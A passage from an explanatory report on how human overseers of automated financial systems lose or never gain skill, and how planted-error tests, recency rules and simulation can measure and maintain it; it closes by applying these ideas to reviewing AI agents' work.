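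Silicon Valley Bank, a California lender that failed in March 2023, is a clearer example of delay, although its failure had nothing to do with trading algorithms. The Federal Reserve's review, published that April, found that supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank was as it grew, and did not make it fix the weaknesses they found quickly enough. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Examiners noted deficiencies in how it managed interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but issued a formal finding only in November 2022. Earlier that year, the bank had changed an assumption in its risk model, which made the risk look smaller without changing what the bank owned. Supervisors needed to understand better how serious the problem was, but, like the OCC at JPMorgan a decade earlier, they also needed deadlines and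 a willingness to enforce them.

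## Whether overseers lost skill or never acquired it

The examiners at Silicon Valley Bank saw much of the problem but acted late. Other overseers did not understand what they were checking, such as the compliance staff who could not explain their own firms' order limits. The evidence on financial overseers mostly describes people who never had the skill. A popular explanation is that automation made overseers worse, because people forget how to do tasks they stop doing. Something like this has happened to accountants, and probably to doctors and pilots, but the evidence for financial overseers is thinner.

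### How automation can remove skill

In the classic paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers of industrial plants automate whatever they can, which leaves operators to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Both tasks become harder once the machine does the routine work.

An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while a novice overshoots the target in both directions. This timing fades without use, so an experienced operator who has only watched for years may act like a novice when taking over a plant that is already malfunctioning. Knowledge fades too, because people easily recall only what they use often. Classroom teaching does not solve this, since people remember little of what they never practise.

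Monitoring is also hard, because even a motivated person cannot pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Some plants made operators write readings in a log, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She called it "an impossible task" for operators to judge whether the computer's decisions are right, since the company installed the computer because it made better decisions than they did.

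An industry could automate, see no harm for twenty years, and get into trouble when the operators who had once done the work by hand retired. In 1983, former manual operators were monitoring many automated plants, and Bainbridge reported a concern that these plants were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have. More reliable machines do not remove the danger, because they give people fewer chances to practise. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review of three fields, concluded that the problems had persisted even though the technology had become faster and more reliable.

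This argument applies to some jobs in finance better than others. A trader who used to work orders by telephone and now supervises an algorithm is much like the plant operator. But most compliance officers never traded, so they had no practice at trading to lose. Automation gave them something new and harder to check.

### Four ways to miss the same fault

Suppose a firm's surveillance software stops flagging a certain pattern of cancelled orders after an update. That afternoon, four compliance officers each miss a case of spoofing for different reasons.

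| Problem | Why the officer missed it | What would reveal the reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deskilling | Used to find such patterns by hand, but no longer can | Does worse than in his own old cases, even with full records and plenty of time |
| Automation bias | Saw the odd orders, but trusted the software's silence | Finds the pattern when he has to judge the orders without the software |
| Losing track | Had not followed the market that day | Finds the pattern after half an hour of catching up |
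| Never learned | Has never known what the pattern looks like | Fails the test, and no old case shows that he could once have passed |

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid's wrong advice or to miss what it fails to flag. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites research finding that this bias affects experts as well as beginners and that training has not prevented it. A refresher course on spoofing would therefore do little for an officer who already recognises spoofing but defers to the software.

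An officer who has lost track of the market needs time to catch up rather than a course. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a sense of what the plant was doing. A risk manager who joins an emergency call ten minutes after an algorithm goes wrong has had no such preparation, however skilled he is.

Accounting researchers often use "deskilling" more broadly. *Can Knowledge-Based Systems Be Designed to Counteract Deskilling Effects?* (Arnold, Collier and colleagues, 2018) applies the term both to professionals whose knowledge fades and to newcomers who never develop it because the technology does the work. This broader use makes some sense, because a bank can lose a skill without any employee losing it. If validators who can price an option by hand retire and their successors learn only to run the software, the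 bank can no longer price options by hand.

Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2022), in *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance*, describe how novices might fail to acquire skill and how experts might lose it. Novices concentrate on completing the software's steps and learn little about the underlying decision. Experts stop taking part in the decision once they trust the system, and the longer they stay out of it, the more they resemble novices. These are propositions for other researchers to test, but they imply that a firm could need different remedies for its newest and its most experienced staff.

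### An accounting firm that forgot what its software did

The clearest case of lost skill in office work comes from an accounting firm in Northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. In 2008 the firm introduced software to handle its clients' fixed assets, such as machinery, buildings and cars. In 2015 managers decided to retire the software so that everyone could use one central system, and the accountants found that they could no longer do the work properly. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) is based on 25 interviews with 16 people at the firm, the software company and an accounting association. The researchers learned of the problem unexpectedly while asking staff about automation in general.

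The task is difficult because a company may write down an asset at one rate in its accounts and another for tax. Suppose a client buys a machine for €100,000 and spreads the cost evenly over ten years in its accounts, deducting a total of €20,000 over the first two years. If the tax rules allow 25 percent of the remaining value each year, the tax deductions for those years are €25,000 and €18,750, or €43,750 in total. Somebody has to record the €23,750 difference and carry it forward correctly, and do the same for every asset as the rules change.

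The software had done this automatically. Some months after it was gone, the tax agency and clients began asking why balance sheets did not match. Nobody had recorded the differences, and one accountant said that she and her colleagues had not known the software had been recording them. The firm had to call in consultants from the software company to trace the errors.

One of the affected accountants had long experience of the work but lost skill because of the software. Two others had joined the department at around the time the software arrived, and it kept them from learning the finer points. The firm noticed neither problem until it needed the accountants to work by hand.

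As a precaution, the firm had made one accountant its expert, responsible for keeping up with the rules and teaching the others. But one colleague recalled often not listening, because the software already applied the rules. The expert disliked the decision to retire the software and left soon afterwards. The software could also show how it made its calculations, but the accountants rarely used that function. Banks that rely on explanation tools for their models could easily have the same experience, because staff who have no reason to open a tool will not learn from it.

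Relying on the software for those seven years was defensible, because it worked almost perfectly and freed the accountants for other tasks. A firm that planned to keep it permanently might sensibly have let the old skill lapse. The managers erred by withdrawing the software without finding out what their staff could still do. The accountants slowly began to recover their skills by studying the rules, working through cases together and attending compulsory training, and by mid-2017 they were clearly improving.

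Rinta-Kahila and colleagues relied on people's memories and did not test anyone's skill before or after. Only four of their interviewees had experienced the loss themselves. The faulty balance sheets are firmer evidence, although staff who are new to a system also make mistakes for other reasons. The accountants were also doing the work themselves, whereas a bank's second line checks other people's work.

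### Why some bankers understood their tools

Callen Anthony spent two years observing four groups in an investment bank. *When Knowledge Work and Analytical Technologies Collide* (2021) describes how the groups checked financial analyses. All four used analytical software, but only some of the bankers understood what it was doing.

In some groups, junior bankers assembled the data and ran the software, and senior bankers interpreted the results. Both routinely took the algorithms for granted without understanding them. In the other groups, juniors also interpreted the results, and seniors gave them feedback on their reasoning and choices. Bankers in these groups were aware of the algorithms and understood how they could affect an analysis.

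The division of labour helps explain how two careful people can approve an analysis that neither understands. The junior knows how to operate the software but does not have to say whether the answer makes sense, while the senior judges the answer without having seen the choices that produced it. Each can reasonably believe that the other has covered the rest. Anthony found that the groups' practices for confirming that an analysis was trustworthy did not necessarily require anyone to understand the calculations.

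Juniors in the groups that divided the work also developed less expertise. If they later became seniors, they would interpret results from software they had never understood. A compliance department could create the same problem by having junior staff gather the evidence on each alert and senior staff decide what it means.

These findings suggest that automation alone does not determine what people know, since bankers in the same institution ended up with different levels of understanding. But Anthony did not assign the groups their ways of working. A more demanding boss or less routine business might have led a group both to discuss its analyses more and to understand them better. The study is also only indirect evidence about risk managers and compliance officers, because the bankers were producing analyses for the business.

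### Auditors without their software

Auditors are a closer match for financial overseers because they check other people's figures. Large audit firms give them software that guides them through each audit, and some systems leave auditors much less to decide than others. Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2018) described experienced auditors who felt that a restrictive system kept them from using their knowledge to decide where to look.

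Dowling, Leech and Moroney (2008), in *Audit Support System Design and the Declarative Knowledge of Long-Term Users*, asked auditors from three major international firms to list the main business risks facing clients in a familiar industry without using their usual software. Auditors whose software normally gave them little help listed more of the relevant risks than those whose software gave them more. The participants had about six years' experience on average, so the weaker ones were not beginners.

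Arnold and colleagues describe a similar comparison by Stuart and Prawitt (2012) of auditors from two firms, one with much more formal procedures than the other. Both groups did equally well on two simple tasks, but the auditors from the more formal firm did significantly worse on two complex ones. If the same is true of banks, a supervisor who tested compliance staff only on routine alerts could miss a serious weakness.

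Neither experiment shows that anyone got worse. Firms with restrictive software may hire different people or train them differently, and an auditor with six years' experience may have used the software since their first week on the job. To show that these auditors had lost skill, a researcher would need their scores from before they started using it.

There is better evidence that software can keep beginners from learning. In an experiment by McCall, Arnold and Sutton (2008), novices who learned a task with a computerised knowledge system did better than those who learned from manual materials while they had the system, but significantly worse once the researchers took it away. A manager who saw only their work with the system would have misjudged which group had learned more.

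Arnold and colleagues then tried to design software that teaches. They gave 67 accountants three days of realistic cases and an expert system to help with them. The accountants had an average of 21 months' experience in handling insolvent companies. Some saw the relevant factors grouped on the screen as experts group them, and others saw an alphabetical list. Some received explanations automatically, and others had to ask for them.

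Before and after the course, each accountant arranged 25 factors on a screen by how closely they were related. The researchers scored how well each arrangement matched that of experts on a scale from 0 to 1, where a score above 0.3 counts as strong agreement.

| Version of the software | Average score after the course | Change since the start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabetical list, explanations on request | 0.197 | −0.015 |
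| Alphabetical list, automatic explanations | 0.248 | +0.018 |
| Expert layout, explanations on request | 0.272 | +0.024 |
| Expert layout, automatic explanations | 0.274 | +0.036 |

The accountants who used the plainest version of the software worked through the same cases as everyone else but came no closer to thinking like experts, at least on this measure. The other groups improved only slightly. The accountants attended whichever session suited their firms, so the researchers could not assign them to versions at random, and the evidence that automatic explanations helped was statistically weak. A better mental map also may not make someone better at finding errors. But the results suggest that firms have some choice over how much their staff learn from software.

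### Doctors, pilots and programmers

In medicine, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. They compared examinations that doctors carried out without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, or about 60 fewer per 1,000 examinations.

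With about 1,400 examinations in the study, chance alone would rarely produce a fall that large. But the study was observational, and Gan and Gan point out that it cannot separate a loss of skill from changes in effort or in the patients. Three months would also be a surprisingly short time for experienced doctors to forget what an adenoma looks like. They may have searched less carefully because they were used to the computer marking suspicious spots. That would still be harmful, but doctors could probably correct it much faster than a loss of knowledge.

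Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots had kept most of their hand-flying skill, even those who said they seldom flew manually. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. This second result is more worrying for finance, because an overseer's work is almost entirely thinking. But Casner and colleagues did not test the same pilots before they had used automation, so they could not measure how much skill each had lost.

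Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 airline pilots on a manual landing approach and found that recent flight practice predicted performance better than total flying experience did. A bank that relies on a risk manager's thirty years in the markets might therefore ask when he last valued a position himself.

Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied people who were still learning. They asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a programming library they did not know, and let a randomly chosen half use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the programmers with the assistant averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. Because Shen and Tamkin assigned the assistant at random, this difference is strong evidence that AI help can reduce learning on a short task. Among those with the assistant, programmers who asked it questions about the concepts learned more than those who had it write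 the code. The study is only weak evidence about what happens to an expert over several years.

### Three explanations of weak challenge in finance

Some of the weak oversight in finance had little to do with skill. JPMorgan's validators rejected models that the bank used anyway, and Citigroup's auditors warned about overridden controls more than a year before the trader's error. Where overseers did not understand what they were checking, three explanations are plausible, and more than one could be true at the same firm.

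#### The skill was lost

The studies of accountants, doctors and pilots make it plausible that overseers lost skill, but there is little direct evidence of this in finance. Much of what overseers now struggle with is new. The surveillance expert who told Culley that he could not read code had never learned to. Overseers also missed large and fairly simple dangers in 2007, when people still negotiated the trades involved.

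Lost skill is more likely among people who used to do the work by hand. The head of an algorithmic trading desk may have spent ten years executing orders and been able to tell immediately when a sale was too large for a quiet market. A market risk manager may have valued positions with a calculator before software did it. If such people have become worse at these tasks, Bainbridge's argument explains why, but studies of compliance officers would not show the decline.

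#### The second line never had it

This explanation fits compliance staff best, because Culley's interviewees mostly described colleagues with no background in algorithmic trading, and the FCA found weak technical knowledge even at some specialist firms. It is less clear that recruitment was the cause, because neither source counted how many second-line staff had worked as traders or programmers, or tracked how that number had changed.

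A firm can also recruit capable people and then prevent them from learning. The junior bankers in Anthony's study were presumably capable, and the novices in the experiment by McCall and colleagues did well until they lost their system. If a compliance department gives its new mathematics graduates a queue of alerts and a set of buttons, hiring more mathematics graduates won't help much. The department would do better to have them investigate some cases from start to finish and defend their conclusions to someone experienced.

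#### The skill moved to developers and quantitative staff

At the accounting firm, knowledge of the tax rules ended up with the software company and one specialist employee, who later resigned. Something similar may have happened at trading firms, where traders' knowledge went into programs that developers and quantitative analysts now maintain. A trading firm's staff as a whole might then know as much as before, but the people with that knowledge would be the ones the second line is supposed to check.

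This has some support in compliance officers' complaints that they have to believe what programmers tell them. But that dependence does not show that compliance departments ever had the knowledge themselves. Some of the traders' knowledge may also never have reached the programmers. The developer at a large investment bank who said he knew no financial models could presumably find a coding error, but might not see why a program that sells in proportion to volume is dangerous in a crash.

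Most likely, compliance staff never learned much about algorithms, while developers gained knowledge that the second line could not easily obtain. Experienced traders and risk managers may also have lost skill, but none of these studies tested financial overseers before and after their work was automated, so they cannot show whether or how much anyone's judgment declined.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

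Banks already hold some of the evidence in their archives. A bank could take validation reports from 2005 and 2025 on models that later turned out to be faulty, and ask independent experts which faults each validator should have found and how many of those they did find. If the same people found most of them in 2005 and few in 2025, they probably lost skill. If the early reports were just as poor, the validators had little skill to lose. The experts would have to compare models of similar difficulty, since a validator who could judge a simple bond model in 2005 might fail on a neural network without having lost any skill.

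Personnel records would help show whether recruitment explains the lack of skill. If the share of second-line staff with trading or programming experience was always low, automation probably didn't cause it. If that share was once high and then fell, the firm lost the skill through its hiring, even if no individual forgot anything.

People usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, so a bank can also test for lost skill by retraining its staff. Suppose it gives 20 faulty models to a group of long-serving risk managers and a group of recent hires, and each group finds an average of 8 faults. The bank can't tell from these scores whether the long-serving managers were once better. If both groups then take a two-day refresher, and the long-serving managers find an average of 15 faults in a new set while the recent hires find only 10, the long-serving managers probably had a skill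 that had lapsed. The bank would need to check that they were not just better at taking courses, perhaps by teaching both groups something unrelated.

Developers could take the same test, with some faults in the code and others in the program's assumptions about the market. If they found both kinds, the firm would still have the knowledge, and the second line would need a way to obtain it independently. If they found only the coding errors, neither the developers nor the overseers would be able to identify faulty assumptions about the market.

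Even a carefully measured decline in a bank risk department's average score may not mean that its staff lost skill. Hedge funds often pay more, so the best validators may leave for them, which would lower the average even if nobody had forgotten anything. A researcher can distinguish departures from lost skill only by following individuals, including the ones who leave.

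## Testing and maintaining an overseer's ability to find errors

A bank can find out whether its staff can catch errors today, without following them for years, by planting known errors in their work and counting how many they find. Software engineers were using planted faults to check their tests by 1978, and Gan and Gan describe how an organisation could test its reviewers in the same way.

### Running a planted-error test

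Whether someone can catch a model's mistakes is too vague a question to test until the test's organiser specifies the error, the deadline for finding it and the evidence the reviewer will have. For example, a validator might have one day to find a volatility input that is wrong by a factor of two, using the spreadsheet and its documentation.

The organiser then collects cases that independent experts have already checked and the reviewer has never seen. With 80 spreadsheets, for example, the organiser would plant one error in each of 40 and leave the rest unchanged. Short extracts work better than whole models, which can take weeks to validate. Someone outside the reviewer's team keeps a list of the planted errors and makes sure none reaches live trading.

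The clean cases are there to count false alarms, since a reviewer who rejected everything would find every error. Signal detection theory combines the two counts in a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of errors found) − z(share of clean cases flagged)

Here z turns a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so z(50 percent) is 0 and z(90 percent) is about 1.28. A higher d′ means the reviewer is better at telling bad cases from good ones.

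| Reviewer | Errors found | Clean cases flagged | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 26 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 1.67 |
| B | 34 of 40 | 16 of 40 | 1.29 |
| C | 26 of 40 | 26 of 40 | 0 |

Reviewer B finds more errors than reviewer A but is worse at telling them apart from sound work. Reviewer C finds as many errors as A but is no better than chance at telling them apart from sound work. Before counting a flag as a false alarm, the organiser should check that the reviewer hasn't found a real error that the experts missed.

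An overseer's speed and confidence are poor substitutes for these counts. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a set of user studies on checking AI agents' work, a new interface helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

#### With and without the automated check

The same reviewer should take the test twice, on different cases of similar difficulty, once with the usual automated checker and once without it. The organiser should also score the checker alone. Each score can be expressed as d′, a measure of how well errors are distinguished from correct cases. If the reviewer and the checker contribute independent evidence and the reviewer uses all of it, the squared d′ for the two together equals the sum of their separate squared d′ values.

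Suppose the checker alone finds 80 percent of the errors and flags 10 percent of the clean cases, which gives a d′ of 2.12. Reviewer A's d′ without it is 1.67. Together they should reach the square root of 1.67² + 2.12², or 2.70, which means finding about 92 percent of the errors at the same false-alarm rate. If A finds only 80 percent with the checker on, A adds nothing. A may be deferring to the checker, or both may respond to the same signs of error. The organiser can see whether A found errors in the unaided test that the checker missed, but let similar ones through in the aided test.

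Scoring the checker again on recent work can also reveal that it no longer works well, perhaps because the bank now trades products the checker was not built for.

#### What 26 out of 40 shows

Reviewer A found 65 percent of the 40 planted errors. Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions, gives a 95 percent interval of about 50 to 78 percent. That is enough to conclude that A falls short of an 80 percent standard for errors like these, but not quite enough to show that A would find more than half of them in the long run. The interval assumes that the errors are independent, so it is too narrow if ten are versions of the same mistake.

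As Gan and Gan point out, the test measures detection of the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. The result therefore doesn't show that A catches 65 percent of the bank's real errors. Real errors are also rarer than planted ones. If 10 spreadsheets in 1,000 were wrong, A would find six or seven of them and flag about 99 sound ones. With about fifteen false warnings for each true one, the business may start to ignore A's warnings.

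A reviewer may also score low because the material lacks the evidence needed to find the errors. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people cannot reliably catch AI agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone. An organiser can check for this problem by giving the same material to a recognised expert. If the expert finds only 27 of the 40 errors, the reviewer needs better evidence more than better training.

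#### Repeating the test

Suppose A finds 22 of 40 new errors a year later, or 55 percent. That is ten points lower, but the 95 percent margin of error on the change is about 21 points either way, so A may not have got worse. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true fall from 65 to 55 percent, the organiser would need roughly 370 planted errors each year. Few banks could give one person that many. Ten reviewers could share them, but the bank would then learn much less about each reviewer than about the group.

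Adding clean cases also helps, and they are usually easier to prepare. In one of Gan and Gan's examples, a test with 100 errors and 100 clean cases estimates d′ with a standard error of about 0.25. Using 400 clean cases reduces that to 0.16, because most of the uncertainty comes from the clean cases when false alarms are rare.

The organiser should also record how much unaided checking and training each reviewer did between tests. Without this record, the bank may find that skill fell but not know what would have maintained it.

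### Why a better checker can leave people less prepared

Gan and Gan's model shows how a sensible organisation could let its reviewers' skill decline because its automated checker is good. The model adds up three sources of evidence about an error, each measured in squared d′: what an untrained person would notice, what a skilled reviewer adds, and what the checker adds. If reviewers flag 5 percent of clean cases, the share of errors they find is Φ(d′ − 1.645), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x.

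Each extra unit of skill improves detection less when the checker is strong. In the illustration, an untrained person's evidence is worth 0.25, the weakest checker's 2.25 and the strongest checker's 16. Raising skill from 2 to 3 lifts detection from 68 to 76 percent with the weakest checker, but only from 99.6 to 99.7 percent with the strongest.

Maintaining skill costs money because practice takes people away from faster automated work and training is an added expense. Without either, skill falls by 15 percent each period. The organisation chooses the amounts of practice and training that minimise their cost plus the expected harm from missed errors. With a strong checker, it saves money by doing less of both.

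After a long spell with a working checker, the checker fails. Reviewers then have only their own skill and what anyone would notice.

| | Weakest checker | Middle checker | Strongest checker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of routine work kept for practice | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| Skill retained | 5.12 | 2.46 | 0.48 |
| Errors found while the checker works | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
| Errors found when it first fails | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
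| Errors found ten periods later | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |

These numbers are illustrative. Gan and Gan chose the costs, the rate of skill loss and the strength of the checkers without estimating any of them from a real organisation, so 21.5 percent is not an estimate of the share of errors that real reviewers would find after an outage.

The managers in the model know that skill will fade, and they bear the full cost of missed errors. They still choose the low reserve because failures are uncommon and the strong checker prevents so much harm between them. Over a long simulated history, the organisation with the strongest checker misses 8.8 percent of errors, compared with 15.0 percent for the organisation with the weakest. During outages, the first misses 41.3 percent and the second 23.0 percent.

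A regulator concerned mainly with outages could require the organisation with the strongest checker to find at least half of all errors whenever the checker fails. This would raise the organisation's costs by about 15 percent. The organisation could also accept more false alarms during an outage. If it flagged 20 percent of clean cases instead of 5 percent, its initial detection rate would rise from 21.5 to 50.6 percent with no extra skill, but staff would have four times as many false alarms to investigate.

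The conclusion depends on the checker being a substitute for skill. If a better checker helped experts notice things that neither could find alone, the organisation might have reason to keep more skill. The studies of colonoscopy and pilots are consistent with the model's account of how lost practice erodes skill, but they did not test this mechanism.

#### Why retraining can come too late

An organisation may plan to retrain its staff once the checker fails. Suppose it needs a skill level of 1 to meet its target, loses 10 percent of its remaining skill each period, and must wait four periods for new training to help. If it starts at exactly 1, its skill falls to 0.90 after one period, 0.81 after two and 0.729 after three, so it misses the target in all three.

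The old skill falls by 10% three times before the last period it has to cover. For it to still be 1 in that period, the starting level S must satisfy S × 0.9³ = 1, so S = 1/0.729, or about 1.372. Skill then falls to 1.235, 1.111 and finally 1.000, just before the new training takes effect.

The organisation can start with less skill if training is already under way. If that training adds 0.1 in each of the next three periods, it replaces the skill lost, and a starting level of 1 is enough. The organisation also needs less if people regain skill by doing the work by hand during the outage. The 10 percent and the four periods are again invented, so a bank would have to estimate its own figures from repeated tests and training records.

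### Ways to keep the skill

| Method | Main cost | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Required recent practice | Time spent on slower, unaided work | Hours may involve little real checking |
| Simulation | Building realistic cases | Staff prepare for the scenarios that designers imagine |
| Recruiting traders or programmers | Higher pay | Their skill can fade too |
| Rotation | Absences, and conflicts of interest on return | Short postings may teach little |
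| Outside audit | Fees and staff time | Auditors may check records instead of ability |
| Examinations | Writing and updating questions | General knowledge may not help with a particular model |

#### Required practice for reactor operators and pilots

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Conditions of licenses* requires a licensed operator at an American power reactor to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role each calendar quarter to stay active. An operator who falls short must complete 40 supervised hours before returning, including a full plant tour and shift handover procedures. Operators must also pass a written examination and an annual operating test as part of a training programme lasting no more than 24 months, according to the text of the rule on FindLaw.

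American airline pilots must have made three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot qualification* lets them use an approved simulator. A pilot who misses the deadline has to make three more under a check pilot's supervision, including a takeoff with a simulated failure of the most critical engine. Renewing this qualification in a simulator is a "routine chore" for relief pilots on international flights, according to Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?*

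Both rules set a clear minimum and give people who fall below it a way to requalify. Banks generally have neither for validators. The study linking recent practice to better manual landings supports such rules, but it was observational, and three landings give pilots little practice at the thinking that manual flight also requires.

The requirement would take more extra time at a bank than the reactor rule might suggest. Reactor operators can meet the minimum by doing their ordinary job, but a validator who normally relies on software would have to set aside time for unaided checks. Ten validators doing 56 hours each quarter would spend 2,240 hours a year on them, more than one full-time job. Reporting and record-keeping also take time. PolicyRisk's *NRC Renews Nuclear License Paperwork* cites an official estimate of 171,299 hours a year for these tasks under the operator licensing rules,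 an average of about 1,800 hours for each of the 94 respondents.

The reactor rule may change. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed a broad overhaul of its reactor regulations in September 2026 (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). The NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026) had listed its operator licensing rules among those due for revision.

#### Who should give the test

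In 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) introduced requirements for training and testing operators on simulators. It also gained the option of examining operators itself instead of relying on the plant's statement that they had passed, according to the Federal Register (1994). In March 1994 it stopped requiring operators to pass an NRC-conducted examination. The following year, NRC's *Information Notice No. 95-24* warned plants about weaknesses that inspectors had found in requalification. Some of these may have existed before the change, so they don't prove that it caused them, but they show why an organisation that tests its own staff needs somebody else to check the tests. NRC inspectors still observe training sessions and review the examination results.

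A bank could copy this arrangement at modest cost. Its staff know the models well enough to plant realistic errors, and an outside auditor could choose some of the cases, watch a test and check the scoring. The auditor would add very little by only confirming that the test took place.

#### Recruitment, rotation and simulation

Culley's interviewees wanted to recruit from trading and programming floors, and there is some evidence for choosing people who know the underlying work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Some of the faults were silent, meaning the code still passed the automatic checks. Beginners found and fixed 17 percent of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. Experience with AI agents made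 no detectable difference. With only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, the exact percentages mean little, but a bank choosing between someone who knows programming and someone who knows the AI tool should probably prefer the programmer.

Validators who are good at finding errors when they are hired may lose that skill. Rotating them into development teams for a few months could help, though they should not later approve models they helped to build. There is little evidence that rotation preserves the skill, so a bank should test validators before and after a posting.

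Simulation has better support. Gan and Gan cite a review of medical education in which simulation with deliberate practice worked better than traditional clinical training for specific skills. Simulation also lets people practise for events that almost never happen. A risk manager might work for ten years without seeing an algorithm run out of control, but could face four simulated cases in an afternoon.

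### Tyler Capital's mock enforcement case

Tyler Capital, the London trading firm that stopped a working algorithm after a ship cut the cables it used, ran an unusually demanding test in the autumn of 2018. It hired a leading American law firm to simulate a market failure and then question Tyler as a regulator would, in a mock lawsuit.

Min and Borch describe a scenario in which Tyler Capital's trading strategies interacted badly, built up large, aggressive positions and set off a market panic while the usual monitoring was not working properly. The firm had to loosen some of its controls to make this possible, because its trading system would not normally have been allowed to behave that way. Staff then had to explain the firm's methods and procedures under hostile questioning.

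The law firm concluded that the protections around the trading system were "extremely strong", but Tyler Capital later formalised and strengthened some of its monitoring procedures.

The exercise tested how failures combine and whether staff can justify their decisions to an outsider, among other things that a set of 80 spreadsheets cannot test. Lawyers are a good choice of outsider because they are used to asking for the document behind an answer.

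But the simulation mainly tested the system and the firm's explanations. Min and Borch do not report how many faults staff found, how long they took or how many they missed, so the result can't show whether a particular risk manager had kept his skill. The firm also paid the people who judged it and helped to create the scenario. Loosening the controls made the scenario more severe, but it also meant the test could not show whether those controls would have worked on the day. A firm could partly fill this gap by planting a fault in the simulation without telling the risk managers what it was, and timing how long they took to find it.

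### How testing programmes go wrong

The easiest mistake is to count course hours. A bank can report that every validator completed 20 hours of training without knowing whether any of them got better at finding errors. An organization can also encourage practice without measuring how much takes place. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to give pilots more manual flying. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency was not well placed to determine how often pilots flew manually, as Gan and Gan recount.

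Announced drills measure how well people perform when they expect trouble. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants who had just seen the agent's code fail caught 12 of 24 silent faults in the next task. When a task with correct code came in between, they caught 1 of 11. The numbers are small, but the difference suggests that alertness can fade quickly. Participants also improved from 28 to 51 percent in the second round, after seeing their results from the first. They may have learned to check better or just realised that the tasks contained hidden faults.

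A bank should therefore tell reviewers that it plants errors, but not when. Mixing a few into ordinary work each month would give a more realistic score than an annual test day. *Human review*, guidance for organisations that use AI from Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, suggests similar "mystery shopping" exercises, which give reviewers deliberately misleading information to check whether their input is meaningful.

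An overseer can score well on a test because its errors are easy to find. Participants in the programming study found 75 percent of the silent faults in one task but only 8 percent in another. A manager who wants a good result can therefore get one by choosing easy errors, even if no one cheats. Participants' own impressions would not have revealed the problem, because they gave high confidence ratings for 79 percent of the faults they missed.

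Past incidents are a good source of harder errors. An organiser could plant a formula that divides by a sum instead of an average, as JPMorgan's did, or a position limit that isn't connected to any system that can stop orders, as at Knight. The organiser should disguise famous cases and retire errors that reviewers have already seen. Some banks might reuse a few secret cases with new staff each year to keep the difficulty steady.

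Finding an error is of little use if nobody fixes it. Gaube and colleagues (2026) write in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is, and whether the available interventions work. A test that ends when the reviewer records an answer covers only the first two factors. JPMorgan's validators could have scored well on such a test while the bank went on using models they had rejected.

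The organiser can let some planted errors go through the normal approval process and withdraw them just before launch. Suppose a reviewer finds 26 of 40, reports 20 to the business, and gets 12 corrected in time. The reviewer's detection rate is 65 percent, but the bank has stopped only 30 percent of the errors. More training could help with the 14 that the reviewer missed. For the six that went unreported, a manager should ask whether the reviewer was too busy or had learned that objecting was pointless. For the eight that the business ignored, the bank needs a reviewer who can block a launch, or a senior manager who will do it. The ICO likewise expects reviewers to be independent, have manageable caseloads and be able to influence senior decisions.

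## What the financial record implies for human oversight of AI

Planting errors would also be a good way to test people who check the work of AI agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks such as writing and testing a program. Some of finance's other methods are harder to apply to AI agents, because a trading algorithm can do far fewer things than a general agent.

### Where the comparison with trading breaks down

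A trading algorithm sends, changes and cancels orders. Every order has a price and a size, so a firm can block any order above a set amount, and a bad trade usually shows up in the firm's profit and loss within minutes. An AI agent that works on a company's software might edit hundreds of files, run commands and write to customers. The company can cap how much the agent spends or how many files it deletes, but there is no such cap on how misleading a report may be. A flaw in the code the agent writes may also go months without causing trouble.

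The case of UBS's mortgage securities is a better guide to much of AI oversight than Knight Capital's collapse, which a working limit would have ended in about a second. UBS's figures looked fine for a long time, and somebody had to ask what they left out to find the problem.

Some agents do resemble trading algorithms. If an agent only issues refunds, for example, a company can cap the size of each refund and the total for the day. But even a narrow system can do harm by giving people wrong information. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) discusses a case in which Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer about a fare and a tribunal held the airline liable.

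### Approving work that arrives faster than people can check it

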